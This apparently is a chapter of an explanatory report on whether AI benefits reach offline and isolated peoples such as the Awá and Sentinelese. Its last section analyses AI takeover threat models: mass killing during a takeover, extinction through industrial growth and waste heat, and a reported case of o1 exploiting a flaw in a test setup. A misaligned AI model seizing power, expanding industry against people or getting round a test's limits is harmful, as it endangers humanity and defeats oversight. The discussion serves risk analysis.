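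Ordinary vaccines protect neighbours too, if enough people have them. When each case of a disease would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak dies out once the immune share is above

1 − 1/R

For a disease with R = 3, the herd immunity threshold is two-thirds of the population, so an unvaccinated child in a district with 90 per cent coverage is fairly safe. But unvaccinated people tend to live near one another, often in the same remote places that have no signal, and high national coverage doesn't protect a valley where only 30 per cent of people have had the vaccine.

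Better seed spreads from farmer to farmer only if they can save and share it. Many high-yielding maize varieties are hybrids. Grain saved from them gives a poorer crop the next year, so farmers have to buy new seed every season. If AI mainly improves hybrids, the gains will go to farmers with cash and a seed shop nearby.

Cheaper goods also hurt some of the people who make them. A family that grows ten bags of maize a year, eats eight and sells two at $30 each would lose $12 if farmers elsewhere adopted a better variety and the price fell to $24. A landless labourer who buys eight bags would save $48. Both are offline and neither used AI. The family would gain only if it also got the seed. With two extra bags to sell, it would earn $96 instead of $60.

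### Does cheap expertise make remoteness matter less?

Doctors, agronomists and good teachers are scarce in remote places because few want to live there. The optimistic case is that AI makes their knowledge almost free to copy, so a village health worker could soon get a specialist's advice on a cheap phone. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly fix gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank also estimates that AI could substantially raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

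Sceptics mainly point to the condition in that forecast. The World Bank itself, in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, lists weak electricity, data, management and institutions among the things that keep countries from turning access to AI into better services. It favours "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific tools that work on ordinary devices and in local languages.

Getting well requires several things to go right in turn, and AI improves mainly one of them. The numbers here are invented:

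| Chance that a sick person... | Remote village | City |
|---|---|---|
| reaches a health worker | 60% | 95% |
| gets the right diagnosis | 50% | 80% |
| finds the drug in stock | 60% | 95% |
| completes the treatment | 80% | 90% |
| **succeeds at all four** | **14%** | **65%** |

If AI raises the chance of a correct diagnosis to 90 per cent in both places, the village rises from 14 to 26 per cent and the city from 65 to 73. The village gains more in both points and proportion, as optimists predict. But it is still 47 points behind the city, down from 51, because better diagnosis doesn't fix the road or restock the empty pharmacy. Even if every diagnosis were correct, the village would reach only 29 per cent.

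AI might help with some of the other steps, such as predicting which clinics will run out of a drug. Robots and drones could eventually make it cheaper to build roads and deliver supplies. For the next few years, though, governments may save more lives in remote areas with motorcycles and a reliable supply of antibiotics than with better AI models.

Relayed benefits depend on trust at every step. A family won't leave its house over a flood warning from a number it doesn't recognise, but it might if the warning comes from a neighbour who was right last year. Too much trust is also a problem. Aitken and colleagues show that a farmer who takes a forecast at face value will be worse off if it is less accurate than her own judgement. A ministry that sends out poor forecasts therefore does harm even if every message arrives.

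### Sharing AI's income across borders

If AI makes a few companies and countries very rich, relayed services and spillovers may pass on only a small part of the gains. Several proposals would share the gains more deliberately, but they differ widely in what they would offer someone without a bank account or identity document.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise costs little while no company knows whether it will win. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between there and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent. World output is about $110 trillion, so a company that made $2 trillion a year would give

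1% × $0.99 trillion + 20% × $0.9 trillion ≈ $190 billion

That would be $95 a year, or 26 cents a day, for each of the 2 billion people offline. The clause sets what companies owe but mostly leaves open how to distribute it, so whether a villager received any of the money would depend on how the fund spent it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a different idea in 2024, *universal basic compute*. Everyone would own a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model, and could use, sell or donate it. An offline farmer couldn't use her share, so she would have to sell it to benefit from it. To do that, she would need a record of ownership in her name and some way to receive the money. A broker might offer to handle this for her and keep most of the proceeds.

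Altman also co-founded World, a project that scans people's irises to verify that each is a distinct human and gives them digital tokens. Its founders have suggested that such a system could one day pay people an income funded by AI. World requires no identity document, which is an advantage for the 800 million people who lack one. But it requires a smartphone app, and the iris scan allows a private company to recognize the people it has scanned. In 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that the project had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data.

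In 2024, a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to give poorer countries access to computing power, data, models and training. Individuals would receive nothing directly. A villager would benefit if her government used the help to improve a clinic or a forecast, but the government might instead build an identity check that shuts her out.

Donors can also pay for things that health workers hand out in person, such as vaccines, which people can receive without opening an account. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumonia vaccines suited to poor countries, to give manufacturers a reason to supply them. The economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues estimated that by 2020 this had helped immunise 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. AI revenue could pay for similar promises on malaria vaccines or drought-tolerant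 seed.

| Proposal | Without a bank account | Without an identity document |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, if the fund pays for services or hands out cash | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Universal basic compute | Only with some other way to get paid | Unlikely |
| World's tokens | Yes, with a smartphone | Yes, after an iris scan |
| UN fund for AI | Indirectly, through public services | Only if those services don't demand one |
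| Advance promises to buy vaccines | Yes | Usually |

Cash aid can also reach people without records. An aid agency can hand out banknotes at a village meeting where neighbours confirm who lives there, much as local officials did before digital payments. It would lose some money to fraud and spend a good deal more on transport. Novissi reached Togolese villages quickly because it sent money by phone instead of delivering it in person, but this meant it missed people without phones.

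All of these proposals also depend on the payer's continued goodwill, which the American aid cuts of 2025 showed to be fragile. If the funding ends, a vaccinated child keeps most of her protection and a farmer can replant any seed she is able to save, but monthly payments and subscriptions to diagnostic models stop immediately.

Nearly every benefit of AI that other people could pass on to isolated peoples would require the contact they refuse. An outsider can't vaccinate a Mashco Piro child without coming close enough to infect her. AI may still benefit her if it helps health workers stop an epidemic in the villages downstream.

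## Does being left alone keep people safe?

Governments and companies need almost nothing from isolated peoples, yet nearly all of these peoples are in danger. Outsiders want the timber, ore or pasture on their land and bring infections when they come for it. This is fairly direct evidence that people can come to harm even when nobody powerful is going after them.

### Who wants the land

In its 2025 survey, Survival International recorded the threats to each of the 196 groups it counted. The table shows approximate numbers of groups, calculated from the survey's percentages. Many groups face several threats, so the rows overlap.

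| Threat | Share of groups | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind of extraction for profit | 96% | 188 |
| Logging | nearly 65% | 127 |
| Mining | over 40% | 80 |
| Drug gangs | over 30% | 60 |
| Agribusiness | over 20% | 40 |
| Government projects such as roads, railways and dams | 19% | 38 |
| Missionaries | over 1 in 6 | 33 |

Of the people in this table, only the missionaries go looking for isolated peoples because of who they are. The others usually want something on the land or a route through it, though loggers and traffickers sometimes shoot people who get in their way.

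Logging comes first partly because hunters, miners and ranchers then use the tracks that logging crews cut to get timber out.

Survival is a campaign group, so it has a reason to emphasise danger, and its percentages count groups under threat, not people who have died. AP's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) reported much the same figures but took them from Survival, so it does not independently confirm them. Academic researchers broadly share the concern. Walker and colleagues, who track isolated villages by satellite, call these societies "critically endangered", though they also found one large population that seems to be doing well.

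### How influenza can destroy a village

Survival International estimates that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. The estimate reflects past contacts, in which outsiders mostly arrived without doctors. Death rates in some well-documented cases were nearly as high. Brazil's government contacted the Panará in 1973, while it was building a highway through their land. Two years later, only 79 of several hundred Panará were alive.

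People who have never been exposed to influenza or measles have no immunity to it, so almost everyone in a village can fall ill in the same week. That can leave nobody well enough to hunt, fetch water or feed the babies, and people die who would have survived with a little nursing.

This gets worse as groups get smaller. *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (Oropeza, 2026) describes three Awá, hunter-gatherers from the eastern Amazon. Two sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa hid from the loggers in their forest until they could hear chainsaws and tractors close by, and then took refuge in a settled community. Sarah Shenker, who directs Survival's work in Brazil, met them there in late 2015. She said they had caught influenza and tuberculosis and become too weak to hunt, and there was nobody else to hunt for them. The loggers could have caused all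 this without knowing the family existed.

Prompt treatment makes survival much more likely. In 2014 a group of isolated people came out of the forest on the upper Envira River, near the border with Peru, and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them, and they recovered.

### The Awá who asked for yams

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá walked up to a post run by the Brazilian agency FUNAI in the Arariboia Indigenous Territory in Maranhão state, near the Guajajara village of Tawari. Villagers filmed the Awá accepting food, and by the next day the federal government had set up a crisis room, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026). The visitors asked for yams and took them back into the forest. Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026) reports that members of the group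 kept appearing over the following days.

Paul (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe reaches out for help in the Brazilian Amazon*, puts the Awá population at about 300, of whom perhaps a third are isolated. If so, the twenty people who came to the post were roughly one in five of the isolated Awá.

Officials treated the visit first as a health emergency. The government said the crisis room's job was to manage any contact and prevent an outbreak, Ferreira (2026) reports in *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta*. The government also called in its Indigenous health service and reaffirmed the Awá's right to decide how they deal with outsiders. It gave no reason for the visit, but acknowledged that protecting the Awá depends on keeping invaders off their land.

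Advocates were more willing to name a cause. Caroline Pearce, Survival's director, blamed the continued invasion of the forest and called on the government to pay for proper protection against loggers and ranchers. Shenker said the Awá had long shown that they did not want contact, and worried that something had forced them into it. Pérez (2026), in *Tribu indígena de Brasil rompió el aislamiento*, notes concern that the visitors, several of them children, were so thin.

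The advocates are probably right. Cleared land surrounds Arariboia, and felling trees dries out the remaining forest, so fires spread more easily and game animals die or leave. An Awá man called To'o told Survival as early as 2002 that his people had very few deer left to hunt. Still, nobody has published the reason the visitors themselves gave. A bad season or the death of a few good hunters could also send a small group out to look for food.

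The Awá had legal protection and close monitoring, but loggers still got in. The law reserves their territory for Indigenous people, the government says its field teams monitor them permanently, and Guajajara volunteers known as the Guardians patrol the land. Better satellite images would not have helped much, because the authorities already knew about the invasions and had not stopped them.

The visit also puts FUNAI in a difficult position. Under a *non-contact policy*, outsiders must not approach an isolated people unless that people seeks contact, and it isn't clear that asking for yams amounts to seeking contact. Handing over food may keep children from starving, but every meeting is a chance to pass on an infection. Suppose the chance is 2 per cent each time. After ten visits it has risen to

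1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 per cent

Staff can lower the risk by leaving food where the Awá will find it and by keeping anyone with a cough away from the post. If hunger is behind the visits, only restoring the hunting will remove the need for them.

### From a forest on Halmahera to a data centre

AI runs on computers, which contain metal, so people who use it may share some responsibility for mines on isolated peoples' land. The nickel mines in the Hongana Manyawa's forest, on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, are a good case for examining how much responsibility they share.

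Halmahera's nickel lies in weathered rock near the surface, so miners strip off the forest and soil to reach it. Trucks carry the ore to smelters on the coast at Weda Bay. Most of it becomes nickel pig iron, a cheap alloy used to make stainless steel. Some is refined further into chemicals for batteries. Carmakers buy nearly all of those batteries, and a few end up in the backup power systems of data centres.

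No published figure seems to exist for AI's share of this demand, but a deliberately high estimate is possible. The world uses about 3.5 million tonnes of nickel a year, roughly two-thirds of it in stainless steel and a sixth in batteries. Suppose companies build 50 gigawatts of data centres in a year, all for AI. Each has batteries that can run it for 15 minutes, with 0.7 kilograms of nickel per kilowatt-hour:

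50 million kW × 0.25 hours × 0.7 kg ≈ 9,000 tonnes

Suppose too that each megawatt needs 5 tonnes of stainless steel for pipes and cooling equipment, and that the steel is a tenth nickel:

50,000 MW × 5 tonnes × 10% = 25,000 tonnes

Together that is 34,000 tonnes of nickel, or about 1 per cent of world demand. The true share is probably lower, because many data centres use nickel-free batteries. If every AI company stopped building data centres, the miners on Halmahera would hardly notice, but a switch to nickel-free car batteries would affect them.

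Gold mining does more damage in the Amazon than mining for any other metal. Electronics account for about 7 per cent of the gold sold each year, and AI hardware is only part of that. Jewellers, investors and central banks buy nearly all the rest. Copper is more important to data centres, which need it for wiring and cooling, but they use only a small percentage of the world's supply.

AI could cause much more mining than its own hardware requires. If it made the world economy grow twice as fast, people would buy more cars and saucepans, and mining companies would look for ore in places that are now too expensive to reach. Companies already use AI to search for deposits. The Hongana Manyawa would then be in more danger from general economic growth than from anyone's plans for them. A misaligned AI that expanded industry for its own purposes would endanger them in the same way.

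### Why non-contact policy is not neglect

Neither a government with a non-contact policy nor a neglectful one sends teachers or nurses to isolated peoples, but the two treat outsiders differently. A neglectful government lets loggers in or leases the land to them. A government that takes non-contact seriously maps a reserve, puts guard posts on the rivers, prosecutes intruders, vaccinates the neighbouring villages and keeps a medical team ready. It also gives up any income from the timber and ore.

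For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian agents left gifts in the forest to draw isolated peoples out, and many of them then died. That experience led FUNAI to abandon planned contact as its normal practice in 1987. According to the government statement that Ferreira quotes, the aim now is to secure the conditions for these peoples to remain isolated if they choose.

International standards require informed consent for projects on Indigenous land. Isolated peoples can't give it, so Survival International concludes that the law rules out all outside development on their land. Indigenous representatives and campaigners adopted a declaration that takes the same view at a meeting in Jakarta in January 2026.

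Some anthropologists think non-contact is a mistake. In 2015 Robert Walker, who leads the satellite research, and his colleague Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that small isolated groups were unlikely to survive in the long run. They expected loggers, miners and missionaries to reach these groups sooner or later, usually carrying disease and without a doctor. They argued that governments should therefore arrange contact themselves, with medical teams who stay as long as people need them. The recoveries on the Envira the year before gave their argument some support.

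Walker and Hill also had a point about the harms of isolation. A child with pneumonia may die in the forest when a cheap antibiotic would have saved her, and her parents can't consider a treatment they have never heard of.

Their plan depends on a government that keeps sending doctors for years after news coverage ends. A government that reliable could probably also keep loggers out, which would remove much of the reason for contact. Planned contact also can't be undone if the money runs out, whereas an isolated group can still come out later, as the Awá did. Most of these peoples know that outsiders exist and have chosen to avoid them. Wamaxuá, an Awá man who has left isolation, told Survival he would say to those still in the forest, "There's nothing in the outside for you!" Survival chose the quotation, and others who came out may feel differently.

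### India's two islands

India watches North Sentinel Island under a rule that officials call "eyes-on and hands-off". The whole island and the sea for five kilometres around it are a tribal reserve. The Coast Guard and marine police patrol the water but leave the Sentinelese alone.

On 29 March 2025 an American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed illegally on North Sentinel Island. *The right not to appear* (González Senosiain, 2026) describes how he studied the tides, came in a small boat and blew a whistle offshore for about an hour. He then went ashore for a few minutes with a GoPro camera, a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, filmed, collected some sand and left without meeting anyone. Police arrested him two days later, and a court sentenced him to 25 days in prison and a fine of 15,000 rupees, less than $200.

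The boundary of the reserve is roughly 60 kilometres long, so a patrol boat can easily be on the wrong side of the island when someone crosses it at night. Automatic cameras or drones could help detect crossings the boat misses, provided they were pointed out to sea. A harsher sentence for Polyakov, who risked starting an epidemic to get some video, might help too.

Online platforms gave that video a possible audience. According to González Senosiain, Survival monitors about a dozen accounts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram that post about isolated peoples and have more than 40 million followers in total. Not all of the people who run them attempt illegal contact. But recommendation systems, a form of AI, promote whatever holds people's attention, and a people that nobody is allowed to film makes a rare and exciting subject. Researcher Amitabh Vikram Dwivedi found a similar pattern for the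 Jarawa, who live on nearby islands and have had more contact. Videos of them circulate online next to practical travel directions. Somebody can now make money from the isolation of the Sentinelese, who are otherwise almost irrelevant to the economy.

Even with these lapses, the Sentinelese have done far better than some of their neighbours. The British founded a penal colony in the Andaman Islands in 1858, when several thousand Great Andamanese lived there. A century later, after epidemics and violence, about 20 were left. The Sentinelese lived on a small island with dangerous reefs, no harbour and nothing the colony wanted, and they shot at people who landed.

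India's restraint there has been easy because the island is worth little to anyone else. Great Nicobar, at the other end of the archipelago, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The Indian government plans to build a huge port on Great Nicobar, which is home to the Shompen, most of whom avoid contact with outsiders. Survival International reports that genocide scholars have warned the project could destroy the Shompen. The government says it won't displace them, but thousands of construction workers would bring new infections to the island even if they all stayed out of the Shompen's villages.

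### Gardens that keep growing

The best evidence that isolated people can flourish comes from a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues. They tracked cleared land and fires in public satellite data, counted houses, and checked whether villages had split in two, as villages often do when they get too big. If cleared land, fires, houses and villages all increase together over several years, the population is probably growing.

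Researchers concluded that the Pano-speaking peoples of Acre, in western Brazil, appear to be thriving. They are the largest isolated population in the world and live in several villages. Smaller groups with no other isolated villages nearby remain extremely vulnerable.

Separate villages that exchange marriage partners and migrants form what ecologists call a *metapopulation*, and some simple arithmetic suggests why it helps. Suppose a lone village has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that wipes it out. Its chance of disappearing within 50 years is

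1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39 per cent

If four villages each independently face a 39 per cent risk of being lost, the chance of losing all four is 0.39⁴, or about 2 per cent. The chance is lower if survivors can resettle an empty site. The risks are never wholly independent, because visitors carry disease between villages, but a people with several villages can recover from losses that would wipe out a people with only one.

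Houses and gardens are an indirect measure of population. Steel tools let the same number of people clear more forest, so gardens can expand faster than the population. Families fleeing loggers in Peru would also add houses and gardens in Acre without an increase in births. The method works only for people who garden, so it would not have detected the Awá or their hunger. The Pano speakers live both on protected land and near the headwaters of remote rivers, so it is hard to know how much the policy helped them.

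Protection can also come too late. Walker and colleagues mention the man known as Tanaru, who died in 2022 after decades as the last of his people. Attacks linked to ranchers had killed the others before FUNAI began keeping outsiders away from his patch of forest, where he then lived undisturbed until his death.

### Being ignored and being left alone on purpose

Two groups of Pacific islands show the difference clearly. In November 1918 a ship carrying influenza docked in Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed. The authorities let the passengers ashore, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa closed his harbour to infected ships, islanders turned back small boats, and nobody there died of influenza. Both territories were about equally remote, and the ship's owners wished neither of them any harm.

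Western Samoans suffered because officials gave their safety too little weight, not because anyone targeted them. American Samoans were safe because people with power thought about them and kept others out. An AI system with no interest in isolated peoples would resemble Western Samoa's administration. To act more like American Samoa's, it would need a reason to turn down a mining lease or hold back a delivery drone.

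A barrier that keeps outsiders away would be the wrong kind of help for most people who are offline. A farmer without a phone wants a road and a clinic, and she already has some immunity to the diseases that outsiders would bring. But her land can attract a mining company, just as an isolated people's forest can. To protect it, she would need a land title that courts enforce, a vote, and a relative who can protest on her behalf. Isolated peoples have none of these, so they have to rely on guard posts.

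Distance has sometimes protected people without any policy. The Sentinelese kept their island for generations before India made a rule about it. Around a million people farmed the valleys of the New Guinea highlands while colonial governments on the coast believed the interior was mostly empty mountains. Steep terrain and malaria in the lowlands kept outsiders away until 1930, when Australian prospectors crossed the ranges looking for gold.

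## Would an AI that took power leave isolated people alone?

If misaligned AI systems took power, distance might protect isolated peoples only for a while, as it did the New Guinea highlanders. During the takeover, the systems would have a reason to act against people who could stop them, but a few families in a forest couldn't. Once the systems were secure, they might build so many power plants, factories and data centres that nobody could live anywhere on Earth.

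No AI has taken power before, so the probabilities in this debate are personal guesses. They still help identify which assumptions a prediction depends on.

### Taking power

A misaligned AI that wanted control would have to deal with anyone who could shut it down, attack its data centres or build a rival, mostly governments, armies and AI companies. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk Q&A site AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might not go out of its way to target people in remote and harsh places. They would pose no threat, at least until they began rebuilding civilisation.

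The AI might not need to kill many other people either. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) points out that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less sure. He writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AI is fairly weak, because a weak AI would find it harder to be sure of winning while its opponents were alive. He thinks deaths could be low partly because human coups tend to kill a small share of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders want subjects to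 rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI might want neither. Greenblatt replied that an AI gaining control gradually would have little use for mass killing, which would provoke a strong response early on and be unnecessary by the end. But if there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass killing.

Isolated peoples would be poor targets at this stage, but the fighting could still harm them. People who fled cities for the forest would bring infections with them. An offline farmer is more exposed because she lives closer to the people an AI might fight and depends on markets. If those markets collapsed, she might be unable to buy medicine, even if neither side had any use for her.

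### How hard it is to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to be conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario. They then looked for exceptions involving nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

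They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, and win human help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people so that it could go after those who survived the initial disaster. Communities that cut themselves off would be a major obstacle. Killing 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

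Isolated peoples are better prepared than most people to survive a disaster, since they already avoid outsiders and grow or hunt their own food. AISafety.info quotes a forecasting tournament that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. If the usual estimate of 10,000 isolated people is right, they could keep humanity above that threshold by themselves, although many of their groups would be too small to last long.

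The RAND study did not model unlimited industrial growth, so its results apply mainly to the first stage. The Existential Risk Observatory makes the related criticism that an AI would need to kill far fewer people to win control than to cause extinction, and would have no deadline once it had control. A group that nobody could find during the takeover might still be living in the forest when the AI decided to use the land.

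### Death as a side effect

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains why a superintelligence that felt nothing at all about people would end up killing them. He gives three main reasons:

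- Living things contain energy and materials that the AI could use. In a line he borrows from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."
- The AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a *Dyson sphere*, and the Earth would freeze.
- Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival.

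The last reason hardly applies to people who hunt with bows. The other two apply to them as much as to anyone.

The energy in living things seems the weakest of the three. All the plants and animals on Earth hold less chemical energy than the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning them would help an AI only at the beginning, before it had built much in space. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could take both the forest and the Sun rather than choose between them.

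The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Soares's post that rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. He thought this more ordinary danger was more likely and more important.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled imaginary civilisations on Earth-like planets and found that if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, the planet could become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. The source of the energy makes little difference, whether it is fossil fuels, nuclear power or the planet's star.

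A rough calculation for the real Earth gives a similar answer. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power and absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If adding a tenth to that heat would ruin the planet, energy use would have to grow 600-fold to do so, which takes a little over nine doublings. The threshold is a tenth because the Sun will brighten by about that much over the next billion years, and climate models suggest the Earth could then start to lose its oceans.

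| Time for energy use to double | Time until waste heat reaches a tenth of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of 1% a year) | about 640 years |
| 10 years | about 92 years |
| 1 year | about 9 years |
| 1 month | about 9 months |

According to AISafety.info, a superintelligence's industry would probably double in size much faster than ours does. If most of its machinery stayed on Earth, the heat would make a garden village on the upper Envira too hot, as well as cities like São Paulo. An AI could avoid this by moving most of the machinery into space, but that would take extra time and the AI would need a reason to do it.

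### Would an AI spare Earth a little sunlight?

Some optimists reply that the solar system is huge, so a superintelligence would have no need for our small part of it. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere but leaves a gap so that light can still reach us. The Earth, with radius r, is a distance d from the Sun, so it catches this share of the Sun's light:

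πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. He might spend $77 on something he wants, but being rich doesn't make him want you to survive.

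We also couldn't expect to trade for the sunlight, because we would have to offer something that the AI valued more than what it could make with that light and couldn't get elsewhere for less.

The argument depends on an AI that wants all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure will produce one, because a company whose AI settled in the woods with a single solar panel would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, used it to start the software, and got the answer that way.

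This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent, but a persistent model need not have open-ended aims. Yudkowsky compares o1 to a chess program that defends every pawn, but that program stops when it wins the game. An AI that took over the world to complete some limited task might have no use for a Dyson sphere. His stronger reply is that there will be many AIs, and one with limited aims might build successors with less limited ones. A single AI with open-ended aims is enough to start the growth, unless the others stop it.

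### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with total power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. He doubts that AIs will be completely indifferent, and saving people would take very little of their resources. He thinks it would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some galaxies would move out of reach during that delay because the universe is expanding, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually control.

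He sees two ways an AI could come to care that much. Training might give it a mild concern for people, or it might expect someone else to reward it for keeping them alive. That could be an alien civilisation it met later, or one it never met, if each side worked out what the other would do and acted as though they had a deal, an idea known as *acausal trade*. Greenblatt later guessed that trade accounts for about 60 per cent of his optimism on this point.

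He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least this slight motivation, and a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or be racing against other AIs, or simply never get around to such a minor task. This gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent

as the chance that slight concern exists and works. He then adjusts for AIs that care a good deal more and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. His guesses for each cause of death, assuming that a takeover happens, come out as follows:

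| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% die on average |

The extinction risks add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die. Together that makes

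25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51 per cent

so about half of all people die on average. This doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to survive in a typical takeover, since the average combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which few people do.

His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much remoteness would help. If the three causes are independent and AIs that want to harm people kill 6 per cent of people on average, an average person's chance of surviving is 0.70 × 0.94 × 0.75, or 49 per cent. If the takeover kills someone in a remote forest only in the 5 per cent of cases in which it kills everyone, that person's chance is 0.70 × 0.94 × 0.95, or 63 per cent. Living far from anyone who could threaten the AI would therefore cut the risk of death from 51 to 37 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from industrial growth, which distance does not protect against.

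In the discussion below his notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. A reader on Redwood Research's own site followed the same reasoning but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little.

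John Clark Levin doubts that partial outcomes are likely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, he argues, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate share. He estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. Isolated peoples such as the Mashco Piro may be an exception to his argument. They wouldn't know what was coming and couldn't fight it, so an AI that exterminated everyone who resisted could still have no reason to kill them.

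### Is a billionth of the universe a small price?

By one estimate, a civilisation that sets out from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. A billionth of that is about four galaxies, each with perhaps 100 billion stars. Greenblatt's critics think he is wrong to treat a small fraction of these resources as a small amount for an AI to give up.

One of them explained the objection with fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer several more galaxies to either. On this view, an AI that cared slightly about people would by default set aside nothing for them. People would survive only if its motivation had some extra feature, such as a liking for variety or rapidly falling interest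 in each additional galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of what it had to keep people alive, however much that turned out to be. He thinks this is fairly natural, since few people would kill everyone on Earth in exchange for another galaxy, even if they cared a lot about what they could do with it. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would behave as his critics predict, but he disagrees with them about how likely such an AI is. One critic thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to ignore the absolute size of what it was giving up.

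Greenblatt's reply shows that slight caring is possible, but it relies heavily on human examples, and an AI's training might not produce anything similar. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Christiano also used human examples. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, on the feelings of strangers and on gods they don't believe in. By this measure, humanity already cares about isolated peoples, because a single Brazilian guard post costs more than $100 a year. Loggers still get into the forest, though.

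The comparison with Brazil is imperfect because a government has to restrain thousands of loggers and ranchers, whereas a single AI in full control would only have to restrain itself. The comparison works much better if several AIs share power, because each might be willing to spare the forest but expect a rival to take it first. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals for the galaxies would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI at war could be defeated because of the delay.

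### Avoidance and trade

A more hopeful argument compares AI and humans to species that share the planet. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers mostly move away because hunting down every jellyfish would waste effort. Most people never think about plankton. A misaligned AI might similarly cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater power makes it easier to wipe out a rival, but also easier to find another source of whatever the two were competing for, so power alone doesn't make extermination more likely.

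This is a fair criticism of the assumption that an AI with different aims must want a war, but it is less reassuring about the second stage. Most species that humans have driven to extinction did nothing to provoke us except live on land that somebody wanted. Wild mammals now make up only a few per cent of the total weight of mammals because farmers needed the space. Plankton are fairly safe from our indifference because we don't build on the open sea. An AI that used the whole surface of the planet would leave no such unused space for people.

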